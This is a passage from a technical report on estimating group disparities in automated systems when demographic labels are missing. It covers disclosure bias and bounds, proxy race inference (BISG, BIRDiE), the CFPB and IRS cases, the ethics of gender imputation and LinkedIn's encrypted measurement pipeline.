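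LinkedIn tried this kind of correction on its voluntary Self-ID survey, which covers about 6% of its US members. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, explain that uncorrected results do not generalise to other members, because different types of people choose to answer for different reasons. The company did not believe it could make the corrected estimates reliable enough to guide decisions. According to Osoba and colleagues, the estimates showed the correct direction of bias, but the size of the bias was hard to calibrate, and size matters when a company decides what to fix. LinkedIn would also have needed to recalibrate the propensity model for every AI system it tested. It chose to estimate race from surnames and locations instead.

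The second row of the table shows one way a correction can get the direction right but the size wrong. Whatever the cause at LinkedIn, the correction is hard to calibrate because the natural benchmark is the true gap among all members, which can't be measured without the missing labels.

LinkedIn's figures suggest that the members who answered its survey are unusually senior. In an internal analysis of the survey, 34.6% of white members and 33.4% of Black members held senior jobs. In a random sample of US members, with race estimated from names and locations, the figures were 23.3% and 21.9%. The survey figures were about 11 points higher for both groups, but the gap between the groups was similar, at 1.2 points in the survey and 1.4 in the random sample. Self-selection can therefore change the level of a metric much more than the gap between groups. However, this is a single comparison,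 and the estimates for the random sample also have errors.

### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator can avoid assumptions about who discloses by using partial identification, as Ramineni and colleagues did with separate data files, and reporting the range of gaps that the missing labels allow. In the example, 2,800 people with errors did not disclose their group. They could all belong to A or all to B, so the gap could be anywhere from −28 to +28 points, even if the evaluator knows that each group has 10,000 members. Without the group sizes, the range is −76 to +78 points.

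The next table shows how much disclosure would be enough. It assumes that errors do not affect disclosure, that the true rates are still 10% and 20%, and that the evaluator knows only the group sizes and the recorded data.

| Share of people who disclose | Possible gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|
| 10% | −26 to +28 points |
| 50% | −10 to +20 points |
| 75% | 0 to +15 points |
| 90% | +6 to +12 points |
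| 95% | +8 to +11 points |

Even with a true gap of 10 points, more than three-quarters of people must disclose their group before the bounds prove that the system does worse on B. Worst-case intervals are conservative but robust, according to He and colleagues, who warn that they may be too wide to act on.

Recording why each label is missing can narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, a 2016 study of HIV in Malawi, separated people whose status was missing for reasons unrelated to HIV, such as careless data collection, from other non-respondents. Bounds that used this information were narrower. Similarly, a company could distinguish people who declined to answer from people who never saw the question. Suppose half of its users disclosed their group, a tenth declined, and the rest, chosen at random, were never asked. Leaving out those who were never asked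 would narrow the table's range of −10 to +20 points to about +3 to +13.

Another option is a sensitivity analysis, in which the evaluator considers only disclosure patterns they find plausible. If people who suffered an error are between half and twice as likely to disclose as others in their group, the gap in the original example is between −12 and +15 points. If the evaluator assumes they are between 0.8 and 1.25 times as likely, the range narrows to between −3 and +5 points, which excludes the true gap of 10. A report should therefore state the assumed ratios next to the range of gaps.

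### Missing labels and the choice of a remedy

Developers also use demographic labels to make a model fairer, and missing labels might change which method they choose. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested this on American census survey data. The four tasks were to predict people's income, their employment, their public health insurance and whether they had moved. Each simulated audit compared an ordinary model with four methods meant to improve it, and recommended one under a fixed rule.

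Tomar divided the data for each task into training and test sets in 28 ways, by year or by state, and ran each version with five random seeds, the numbers that control a program's random choices. This produced 560 combinations, which Tomar calls clusters. Tomar then hid labels in each cluster in ten ways. Seven hid them completely at random, leaving between 80% and none of the labels. The other three left 50%, 20% or 10%, but one large group defined by race and sex kept its labels at four times the rate of the other groups. Tomar tested four rules for choosing a method in each case and compared the results with an audit that had every label, for a total of 22,400 comparisons.

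Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of these comparisons, but rerunning an audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8% of cases. An auditor who published only the first figure could blame missing labels for instability that occurs even with complete labels.

With no labels, the recommendation changed 60.2% of the time, more often than in the reruns. Much of this was an artefact of how the audit handled ties. Two of the methods do nothing without labels, so they produced the same model as ordinary training, and the audit chose between these identical models alphabetically. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the figure fell to 43.7%.

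The two comparisons are not equivalent, as Tomar acknowledges, because a new seed also changed which people were sampled, while hiding labels did not. Rerunning on the same people would probably change the recommendation less often, and some of the missing-label results might then exceed that lower baseline. The finding also depends somewhat on which methods are compared. With only three of the five methods, the recommendation changed in 41.4% of cases when 10% of labels remained and label loss depended on the group, slightly above the 39.8% for reruns.

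Tomar hid the labels only from training and from the methods that adjust the model. Tomar still used every label to evaluate the results and choose a method, so the audit's group metrics never had the problem in the worked example. The study therefore shows that the recommended remedy was often unstable even when the evaluator knew everyone's group, but it does not show that an evaluation can do without labels.

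Tomar proposes that audit reports disclose nine things.

| What to report | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| Every method the audit could have recommended | Treating a change in the list of methods as a real effect |
| The rule for choosing, including how it breaks ties | Reading a recommendation without its conditions |
| Methods that produce identical predictions | Treating a new name as a new model |
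| How often results change in reruns with complete labels | Blaming missing labels for ordinary variation |
| The share of labels available and the number of unknown records | Taking claims about coverage on trust |
| Whether labels are missing at random or depend on the group | Assuming that all groups lost labels equally |
| Gaps between intersectional groups | Missing harm behind a smaller gap in race or sex alone |
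| The worst-served group's accuracy, next to overall accuracy | Mistaking a loss for everyone for harm to one group |
| Which group is worst served, and how often this changes | Treating an unstable result as a stable one |

The last three belong in the report because a reader who saw only the gap could think a method had helped when it had also lowered accuracy. Setting a separate threshold for each group to equalise their error rates, for example, reduced the largest error-rate gap between intersectional groups by 8.7 points, but it lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-served group.

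New York City already requires some of these disclosures for hiring software, whose audits must state how many people's categories are unknown. Tomar knew of no standard that requires the rerun baseline, the check for identical models or the stability of the worst-served group. The reason labels are missing is the hardest item to supply. Tomar knew the reason because the simulation imposed it, but a real auditor can often only rule out that labels are missing completely at random and show how the results would change under the other patterns.

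### Raising disclosure rates

Evidence on what persuades people to disclose their group is limited. The Behavioural Insights Team (2021), a British organisation that tests ways of changing behaviour, said this of recruitment and noted that applicants are often less likely to disclose their sexual orientation than their gender or ethnicity.

More people may disclose their group if the reason for asking is explained better. New York's health insurance marketplace gave applicants a fuller explanation of why it asked about race and ethnicity, and trained the staff who help people apply. *New York State of Health Pilot* (Planalp, 2021) reports that the response rate rose by 20 percentage points for race and 8 for ethnicity. Applicants could decline to share the information but could not leave the question blank. The state changed both the explanation and the training, so it is unclear from the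 overall increase which mattered more.

In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He and colleagues propose that an independent organisation should ask job applicants for their demographic details only after they know the result, and keep the employer from knowing who answered. This should reduce the pressure to take part. But a rejection might affect an applicant's willingness to answer, which the study leaves as an open question. If rejection deters one group more than another, selection rates will have the same problem as the error rates in the worked example.

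Payment appears to make a large difference to which data-sharing arrangements people say they would accept. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe and analysed 795 of the responses. Participants rated different arrangements for sharing their data to check hiring software for bias, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

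| Arrangement | Average acceptance |
|---|---|
| No payment | 40 |
| $1 gift card | 59 |
| $5 gift card | 80 |
| A commercial company stores the data | 57 |
| A research centre stores the data | 77 |
| Anonymous and encrypted data | 76 |
| The same, divided so that nobody holds all of it | 86 |

These scores are not disclosure rates, so an average of 40 does not mean that 40% of people would answer. The participants were also already taking part in a paid online survey. Their own accounts of what mattered were unreliable. They placed payment near the bottom when they ranked the features directly, but it had the most influence when they chose between complete arrangements.

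Payment could also change who answers. A $5 gift card raised acceptance by 42 points among people under 45 and by 27 points among older people. Non-white participants were more willing than white participants to share data with only basic privacy protection (scores of 80 and 74), so minorities may not always disclose less.

An evaluator with a limited budget may learn more by paying a random sample of the people who did not answer than by offering everyone a smaller payment. In the worked example, 2,000 randomly chosen non-respondents would include about 1,000 from each group. If they all answered, the observed error rates would be about 10% for A and 21% for B, which would reveal the gap that the voluntary answers had hidden. Paying each person $5 would cost $10,000. Some people would still refuse, but the evaluator could calculate worst-case bounds for this smaller sample, where far fewer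 labels would be missing.

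## Estimating gaps from inferred race or gender

An evaluator who has no race or gender labels and cannot ask people for them may be able to infer them from a proxy, such as a name or address. But a method that guesses most people's race correctly can still badly misstate the gap between groups, because its mistakes are often related to the outcomes the evaluator wants to compare.

### How BISG works

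Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) began in American health research, where insurers and hospitals often lacked data on race. It combines two census tables. One gives the racial make-up of the people with each surname, and the other gives the share of each racial group that lives in each area.

If r is a race, s a surname and g an area, Bayes' rule gives

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) ÷ P(g | s).

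The census tables do not supply P(g | r, s), which is, for example, the share of Black people named Smith who live in a particular area. BISG therefore assumes that surname and location are independent among people of the same race, so that P(g | r, s) = P(g | r). The denominator is the same for every race and only makes the probabilities add up to 100%, so the formula becomes

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

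where the sum covers all races r′.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and one of them lives in an area where Black people are three times as likely to live as white people are.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the surname | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Relative frequency of the area | 1 | 3 |
| Product | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Product ÷ 1.8 | 33% | 67% |

"Three times as common" means that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the area. Most of the residents may still be white. If the whole population has five white people for every Black person, the area has five white people for every three Black people.

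The independence assumption is never exactly true, partly because relatives often share a surname and live near each other. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) points out that broad racial categories also lead to violations. The census counts people of Indian and Chinese origin as Asian, but an Asian person named Gupta is more likely than other Asian people to live in the eastern US.

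The probabilities can also be wrong for a company's customers even if they are right for the general population. If white people are twice as likely as Black people to become customers, the person in the example has a 50% chance of being Black, not 67%. An evaluator who knows the overall racial make-up of the customers can correct for this.

Despite these weaknesses, BISG is fairly accurate. McCartan and colleagues took the most likely race under BISG for each of a million North Carolina voters. This prediction matched the voter's self-reported race 76.2% of the time using the voter's county and 79.6% using the census block. A variant called BIFSG also multiplies by a factor for the first name.

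### Two ways to turn probabilities into a gap

A thresholded estimator assigns each person to a group if the probability passes a cut-off, such as 50% or 80%, and drops anyone who passes it for no group. It then compares the groups as if the labels were real. A weighted estimator counts each person partly in every group. If the person in the example gets a loan, that adds 0.67 of an approval to the Black total and 0.33 to the white total. The weighted approval rate for group u is

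Σ P(A = u | Zᵢ) × Ŷᵢ ÷ Σ P(A = u | Zᵢ),

where Zᵢ is person i's proxy information and Ŷᵢ is 1 if the lender approves the loan and 0 otherwise.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) compares the true gap with the thresholded estimate under two hypothetical lending policies. There are two neighbourhoods with 100 applicants each, and the only proxy is an applicant's neighbourhood.

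| Neighbourhood | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Policy 1: approved, A and B | Policy 2: approved, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 70 | 30 | 100% and 100% | 70% and 80% |
| Low-income | 30 | 70 | 0% and 0% | 20% and 30% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the thresholded estimator treats everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as a member of A and everyone in the low-income neighbourhood as a member of B. The weighted estimator counts each high-income applicant as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B, and each low-income applicant as 0.3 of a member of A and 0.7 of a member of B.

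| | Policy 1: A, B and gap | Policy 2: A, B and gap |
|---|---|---|
| True rates | 70%, 30%, 40 points | 55%, 45%, 10 points |
| Thresholded | 100%, 0%, 100 points | 73%, 27%, 46 points |
| Weighted | 70%, 30%, 40 points | 59.2%, 40.8%, 18.4 points |

Under policy 1, the lender considers only income. Thresholding misclassifies the 30 successful members of B as members of A, and the 30 unsuccessful members of A as members of B, so the gap between neighbourhoods appears as a gap between races. The weighted estimate equals the true gap between races.

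Under policy 2, the lender favours B by 10 points in each neighbourhood, but B still has a lower overall rate because more of its members live in the low-income one. The weighted estimate is now too high as well. It gives neighbours from different groups the same approval rate, so it leaves out the preference for B that narrows the true gap.

### When the weighted estimator is right

Chen and colleagues derive the size of this error. With accurate probabilities and a very large sample,

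weighted rate for u − true rate for u = − E[Cov(A = u, Ŷ | Z)] ÷ P(A = u).

The covariance measures whether members of u are approved more or less often than other people with the same proxy information, such as their neighbours. With two groups, it equals p × (1 − p) × d, where p is u's share of the neighbourhood and d is u's approval rate minus the other group's. In both neighbourhoods under policy 2, the covariance for group A is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−10), or −2.1 points. Dividing by A's share of all applicants (one half) and reversing the sign gives an error of +4.2 points. The error for B is −4.2 points, so the estimated gap is 8.4 points too large.

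The error is zero if the proxy identifies everyone's group perfectly, because p is then always 0 or 1. It is also zero if people with the same proxy information have the same approval rate whatever their group, or if the differences cancel out.

Some automated systems meet the second condition. The Dutch student-grant rule did, because it scored students only on education, age and distance. If a proxy were based on those three characteristics, a weighted estimate of the gap in high-risk ratings would be correct, but a weighted estimate of the gap in error rates might not be.

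In most other settings, an evaluator suspects that the disadvantaged group also does worse than its neighbours. If that is true, the weighted estimator understates the gap. Suppose policy 2 favoured A instead of B by 10 points in each neighbourhood, with approval rates of 80% for A and 70% for B in one and 30% and 20% in the other. The true gap would be 30 points and the weighted estimate 21.6. The thresholded estimate would still be too high, at 54.

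### The test on mortgage records

Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which recorded applicants' self-reported race. The public records leave out surnames, so the only proxy was the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract.

Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Its estimated approval rates were about right for white applicants but too low for the other two groups. The applicants it classified as Black lived in heavily Black tracts, where Black applicants had lower approval rates than Black applicants in mixed tracts. Weighting understated the same gaps, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

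As Chen and colleagues raised the cut-off from 50% to 90%, the share of applicants whom the method could not classify rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement of the gap tended to grow. They warn against concluding that a low cut-off is best. The gap was less overstated at 50% only because errors in opposite directions partly offset each other, which might not happen in other data.

The pattern did not hold for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who more often lived in mixed areas. Thresholding could overstate or understate their gap with white applicants, and weighting understated it only slightly. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as halving every thresholded gap.

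### The dispute over car loans

These errors matter because American regulators have used BISG in enforcement. Lenders generally may not record the race of car loan applicants, although they must for mortgages. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) therefore used BISG to look for racial differences in the price of car loans. In 2013, its analysis supported a $98 million settlement with the lender Ally, including $80 million for borrowers. Cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota followed in 2015 and 2016.

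In a 2014 study for a lenders' trade association, Baines and Courchane tested BISG on mortgage data with known race and found that it overstated racial gaps. Chen and colleagues attribute the overstatement to thresholding, which they say mixes differences between places with differences between races. Republican staff of a House of Representatives committee published a series of reports on the cases, the first with "junk science" in its title.

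The critics were right that the method could exaggerate a gap, but this does not show that Ally's borrowers were treated equally. Under policy 1, the thresholded gap is two and a half times the true gap, which is still 40 points. The error may also run in a different direction for car loans than it did in the mortgage data. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) cites later research on loan approvals in which inferred race made disparities look smaller. Nobody could check the Ally estimate directly, because the law had kept lenders from recording borrowers' race.

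### Proxy race in regressions

Regulators and companies often use regression to estimate how much an outcome differs between groups after accounting for other factors, such as age. Xin and colleagues studied what happens when the race in the regression is inferred. The question has become more urgent because insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have considered using inferred race to test for discrimination.

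In a regression with only race labels, the estimate for people labelled Black is an average over everyone with that label, including those who are not Black. If n(k→j) people truly belong to group k but carry label j, and βₖ is group k's true average, then the expected estimate for label j is

Σ n(k→j) × βₖ ÷ Σ n(k→j),

where the sums cover all groups k.

Xin and colleagues applied this to 1.85 million voters in 100 North Carolina ZIP codes, whose race was on the voter register. They gave each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for someone of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. The premiums were quotes for a standard driver with a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord, so a racial gap could come only from age, gender or location. They then labeled each voter with the most likely race according to BIFSG.

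The labels were right for 81% of voters, but much less often for Black voters than for white voters. The method labelled 32% of Black voters as white and 7% of white voters as Black. Because there were so many white voters, that 7% made up more than a fifth of the people labelled Black.

Voters who reported their race as Black faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than those who reported it as white. To isolate the effect of mixing true groups under one inferred label, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's true group and then sorted voters by inferred race. People labelled Black averaged $2.08 above the true white average, and people labelled white averaged $0.37 above it because many of them were Black, Hispanic or Asian. This reduced the gap between people labelled Black and people labelled white to $1.71.

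The table compares these results with those from the actual premiums. Figures are in dollars a month above the figure for white voters. The adjusted figures account for age, gender, and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment.

| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Inferred race | Self-reported, adjusted | Inferred, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
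| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

Mixing alone shrank every gap, but with the actual premiums the Black–white gap came out 29% too large. The errors varied with the racial makeup of the ZIP code. On average, the method labelled about 541 too few people Black in each ZIP code, but this shortfall tended to shrink by about 22 for every 100 Black voters above the number implied by the statewide share. This suggests that the method tended to label white people in heavily Black areas, who faced those areas' premiums, as Black, and Black people in whiter areas as white. The same process produced the exaggerated gap in Chen and colleagues' first lending policy.

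After adjustment for the other factors, the gap for Black voters was still 31% too large with inferred race. For the other groups, the results were nearly the same with inferred and self-reported race. Xin and colleagues conclude that such a test can serve as a diagnostic tool but not as a definitive measure of discrimination.

They also prove that mixing must reduce the overall variation between groups if mistakes are balanced, with as many white people labelled Black as Black people labelled white. They describe the North Carolina errors as roughly balanced, but the method labelled 140,072 Black voters as white and 82,036 white voters as Black. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover these data, although mixing did shrink the gaps.

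The example also suits weighting unusually well, although these regressions did not use it. Since the premiums depend only on ZIP code, age and gender, a weighted estimate with accurate probabilities based on all three would have given the correct unadjusted gap. Real premiums also depend on credit and driving records, which may differ by race among neighbours.

### Using surnames to correct the estimate

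McCartan and colleagues replace the weighted estimator's assumption with the assumption that, among people of the same race in the same place, surname makes no difference to the outcome. Their method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), lets race affect the outcome directly.

Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from people with two surnames in one town. According to BISG, 80% of those with the first surname are Black and 20% are white, and the shares are reversed for the second. The lender rejects 70% of applicants with the first surname and 40% of those with the second. If surname has no effect of its own, then

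0.8 × Black rate + 0.2 × white rate = 70%,

0.2 × Black rate + 0.8 × white rate = 40%.

The only solution is a rejection rate of 80% for Black applicants and 30% for white ones, a gap of 50 points. The weighted estimator gives 64% and 46%, a gap of 18 points, because it treats Black and white people with the same surname as equally likely to be rejected.

Real data contain thousands of surnames and only a few racial groups, so there are many more equations than unknowns. Solving them directly can produce impossible answers, such as a rejection rate of 110%. BIRDiE instead fits a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0 and 100% and can also use data from one place to help estimate rates in another.

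McCartan and colleagues tested the method on the million North Carolina voters. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters.

| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 54.6 points |
| Weighted | 24.1 points |
| Thresholded, most likely race | 32.5 points |
| BIRDiE, two versions | 47.9 and 48.5 points |

Thresholding understated this gap, although it had overstated the main gaps in the mortgage data. BIRDiE removed about 80% of the weighted estimator's error but still understated the gap by 6 points. Using census blocks instead of counties improved the results only slightly. For estimating a gap, having probabilities that are correct on average matters more than having probabilities close to 0 or 100%.

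The assumption about surnames will be wrong if a lender discriminates by name. It can also fail if surnames reveal differences within a racial group, such as those between Japanese and Vietnamese Americans. An evaluator can sort surnames by likely national origin, add that to the model and see whether the gap changes. But without race labels, an evaluator cannot tell from the data whether the assumption is true. Agreement between the two methods cannot serve as a check either. McCartan and colleagues prove that within a given place, the methods agree only if the proxy is perfect or the weighted estimate shows no gap.

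BISG also needs census tables of names, which many countries lack. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the tables with lists of names typical of each group. This method did as well as ordinary BISG on voter records from Florida and North Carolina, and the paper also uses it to predict religious sect in Lebanon. The paper still relies on BIRDiE to estimate gaps from the probabilities.

### Bounds on racial gaps in US tax audits

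An evaluator who trusts neither assumption may be able to use both estimators as limits. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not record taxpayers' race. They used about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. With BIFSG, they estimated the probability b that each taxpayer was Black.

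They compared the weighted estimate with a linear one, which is the slope of a line fitted to audit rates at different values of b. In the two-surname example, the rejection rate rises by 30 points as the probability of being Black rises from 20% to 80%, so the slope is 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50 points. If D is the true gap and A is 1 for Black taxpayers and 0 for everyone else, then

weighted gap = D − E[Cov(Ŷ, A | b)] ÷ Var(A),

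linear gap = D + E[Cov(Ŷ, b | A)] ÷ Var(b).

The true gap lies between the two estimates if both covariances are positive. This requires two things to hold on average:

- Among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who are Black face more audits.
- Among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits.

Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both. Black taxpayers are less likely to be married, and unmarried people who claim tax credits for children may face closer checks. Some research has also linked distinctively Black names to lower incomes among Black Americans, and audit rates are higher at some lower income levels.

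They also tested these conditions using the self-reported race of about 2.5 million taxpayers from North Carolina's voter register. Both covariances were positive and statistically significant. Results were similar with the registers of six other states, though they could match far fewer taxpayers there.

The estimated national gap was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which means the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The general bounds that Kallus and colleagues derived for separate data files could not even show which group was audited more. The narrower range depends on the two conditions holding nationally, and the evidence for them is weaker in some subgroups. The North Carolina data could not confirm the second condition among people who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers.

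Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the credit. The IRS selected most of these audits automatically, without using race. Simulations by Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the choice of target was largely responsible, as it was in the health programme that predicted costs instead of illness. Selecting returns by wrongly claimed credits led to more audits of Black claimants than of others, while selecting them by total unpaid tax would have led to fewer.

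The North Carolina records labelled less than 2% of the returns by race, but they let the researchers check the accuracy of the probabilities and the direction of each estimator's error. A company could run similar checks by asking a random sample of its customers for their race.

### Whether to infer gender at all

Better statistics cannot resolve the objection that nobody should infer race or gender at all. Critics have made this case most fully about gender. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, accept much of it but defend a limited use of inferred gender.

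They call any inference of gender "prediction", and reserve "imputation" for predictions used only to describe a system or process as a whole. Guessing the gender of 100,000 job applicants to estimate whether a program rejects women more often is imputation, while guessing a visitor's gender to choose which advertisement to show is only prediction.

Dong and Wang consider a prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and argue that every gender prediction does so to some degree. A prediction can misgender someone, which is a direct harm. Even a correct one relies on the assumption that an outsider can read gender from a face or name, and so reinforces norms about how men and women should look. Most systems also offer only two categories, which leave out nonbinary people.

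But in their view, an illegitimate prediction can still contribute to a valid measurement, because some discrimination depends on how others perceive a person. If a recruiter assumes that a woman named Alex is a man, a gender label based on her name may suit a test of the recruiter's bias better than the gender she reports. The same label would be wrong in a study of whether women get fewer interviews.

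Dong and Wang use the writer Julia Serano's distinction between traditional sexism, which disadvantages women and femininity, and oppositional sexism, which targets people who do not conform to gender norms, including transgender and nonbinary people. They argue that imputation can measure traditional sexism but is unsuitable for measuring oppositional sexism. For example, suppose a system makes errors on 10% of men and women but 40% of nonbinary people, who are 2% of its users. A method that divides nonbinary users equally between men and women will show an error rate of 10.6% for both groups and no gap.

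They would allow imputation only if it has a benefit the evaluator cannot get by other reasonable means, such as linking records to people's own answers. The evaluator should also define the attribute narrowly, for instance as "perceived gender based on a resume", and report only totals. They recommend using continuous scores instead of assigning each person to a category, for the same statistical reasons Chen and colleagues give.

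Their three case studies lead to different judgements. Classifying people in AI-generated pictures by gender does not misgender anyone, because the people are not real, but it still reinforces gender norms. Measuring men's and women's screen time in films from actors' faces is harder to defend, because audiences also rely on voices, clothes and dialogue. Identifying the actors and consulting their biographies would probably be more accurate, but it would require facial recognition, which raises its own ethical problems.

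Names are the most disputed case. Gautam and colleagues, whose analysis Dong and Wang discuss, consider it unacceptable to infer real people's gender from their names. They also doubt the results, because names do not reliably indicate gender and researchers often confuse sex assigned at birth with gender identity or perceived gender. Dong and Wang agree that the practice cannot be made legitimate, but argue that evaluators can reduce the errors by asking recruiters what gender they perceive from each name, and that refusing to measure may leave discrimination undetected.

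They add that declaring all imputation invalid can help opponents of anti-discrimination law, citing the attacks on the CFPB's use of inferred race. That risk is a reason to judge each estimate on its merits, but it isn't evidence that any particular estimate is accurate. The critics' motives did not affect whether the CFPB's method exaggerated the gap.

Even an evaluator who promises to publish only totals must first make a guess about each person, and someone could later use those guesses for another purpose. Dong and Wang acknowledge that the boundary is hard to maintain, since BISG began as a way to study health disparities but can also be used to target advertisements at individuals. Their test also leaves much of the weighing of benefits and harms to the evaluator, who may never hear from the people whose gender is guessed.

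## Measuring gaps without exposing individual records

A table that links people's group labels to their outcomes can be leaked or used to target the people in it. LinkedIn, Airbnb and Meta have each built a system meant to measure gaps between groups without giving anyone a readable list of named people, their race and their results. The systems differ in whom they require people to trust and in how much accuracy they give up.

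### Encrypted matching, encrypted sums and added noise

Encrypted matching lets two parties join their records without showing each other who is in them. Each party encrypts its ID numbers with a secret key, and the other party then encrypts the results with its own key. The encryption must give the same result whichever key is applied first. For example, if one party's key is "multiply by 3" and the other's is "multiply by 5", member number 7 becomes 105 in either order, so the two parties' records for that member match. Real systems replace multiplication with an operation that nobody can practically undo without the key.

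Additive homomorphic encryption lets someone add numbers without being able to read them. Powers of two illustrate the idea. Multiplying 2³ (8) by 2⁴ (16) gives 2⁷ (128), which adds the exponents 3 and 4 without handling either directly. In a real scheme, only the holder of the secret key can turn the result back into 7. The scheme also lets someone multiply an encrypted number by a known number, but not divide or compare two encrypted numbers.

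Encryption hides the inputs to a calculation, but the result can still reveal information about individuals. Suppose a test finds 50 errors among Black members, then finds 49 when repeated without one member. Anyone who sees both results knows that this member is Black and that the system made an error about her.

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise, so that one person's record has little influence on the result. A parameter, ε (epsilon), sets the limit. For any two values x and x′ that a person's record might have, and any set of results S,

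P(result in S, given x) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, given x′).

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. The local version adds noise to each record before anyone combines them. The global version adds noise to the totals, which distorts the results less but requires someone to hold the true records.

### LinkedIn's system step by step

LinkedIn uses all three techniques in its Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation (PPRE), which tests how its AI systems treat US members of different races. Osoba and colleagues described the version in use in June 2026. The company's responsible AI testers hold the race data, while the product team holds the scores and outcomes of the system under test.

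The race data combines BISG probabilities with survey answers from the roughly 6% of US members who disclosed their race. The testers first apply randomised response to the survey answers, a local form of differential privacy that changes some answers at random. With k categories, the chance that an answer stays the same is

e^ε ÷ (e^ε + k − 1).

LinkedIn uses six categories and sets ε at 4.5, so e^ε is about 90 and the chance that an answer stays the same is 90 ÷ 95, or 94.74%. The other 5.26% of answers change, with equal probability, to one of the other five categories. Of 10,000 members who said they were Asian, about 9,474 would keep that label and about 105 would move to each of the other categories. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that an ε of 4.5 would be high for a system that relied on this protection alone.

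The testers then reduce any probability above 82.5% to slightly below that level and spread the difference over the other categories. Otherwise, a probability of 100% would reveal that a record came from the survey.

1. The testers encrypt member IDs with their matching key and the race probabilities with a separate key. They send both to the product team and delete their own readable copy.
2. The product team encrypts the IDs again with its own matching key, shuffles the rows and returns them. The shuffling prevents the testers from recognising members by their position in the table.
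3. The product team encrypts its own member IDs with its matching key and its test values, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct result, with homomorphic encryption. It sends both to the testers.
4. The testers encrypt the product team's IDs again with their matching key. Both tables now have doubly encrypted IDs, so the testers can join them. They then delete the IDs.
5. The testers decrypt the race probabilities and use them to weight the test values, which they still cannot read. For each group, they calculate an encrypted sum of the weighted values and an encrypted sum of the weights.
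6. The testers multiply both sums by the same secret random number and send them to the product team, which decrypts them and divides one by the other.

The two sums have to stay separate until the end because homomorphic encryption does not support division. Together they give the weighted estimator, in which each member counts partly in every group. The table shows the calculation for three members and one group, with the probabilities multiplied by ten because the encryption works only on whole numbers.

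| Member | Probability × 10 | Error (1) or not (0) | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 14 | | 9 |

The group's error rate is 9 ÷ 14, or 64%. If the secret number is 37, multiplying both counts by it gives 333 and 518. The product team receives only these two products, which give the same rate.

Multiplying the two sums by a secret number, called masking, is meant to hide them from the product team, but the protection is weak. The largest number that divides both 333 and 518 is 37, so the product team can find the mask and recover the sums, 9 and 14. The same method works for much larger numbers whenever the two sums have no common factor, which is true of about 61% of pairs of large random numbers. Although the sums describe groups rather than individuals, a team that recovered them from two nearly identical tests could learn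 something about the members it had left out of one.

LinkedIn relies on rules to prevent such comparisons. Each test needs approval and a minimum number of records, and Badrinarayanan and colleagues write that a product team may not repeat a test with only a few members changed. These rules matter because PPRE adds noise to the survey answers but not to the final results.

The encryption limits which calculations are possible, so the product team sorts and compares scores before encrypting them. To estimate sampling error, the testers draw 1,000 random resamples of the encrypted table and calculate the sums for each. Each team creates its own keys, keeps them only in working memory and destroys them after the test. The teams also delete every member-level record, so only the group results remain.

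Neither team ever holds a readable table that links a member's ID, race probabilities and test values. However, both teams work for LinkedIn, and they could rebuild that table if they kept their data and shared their keys. The encryption therefore protects each team's data from the other more than it protects members from the company. Members who do not trust the arrangement can opt out.

### How far to trust LinkedIn's results

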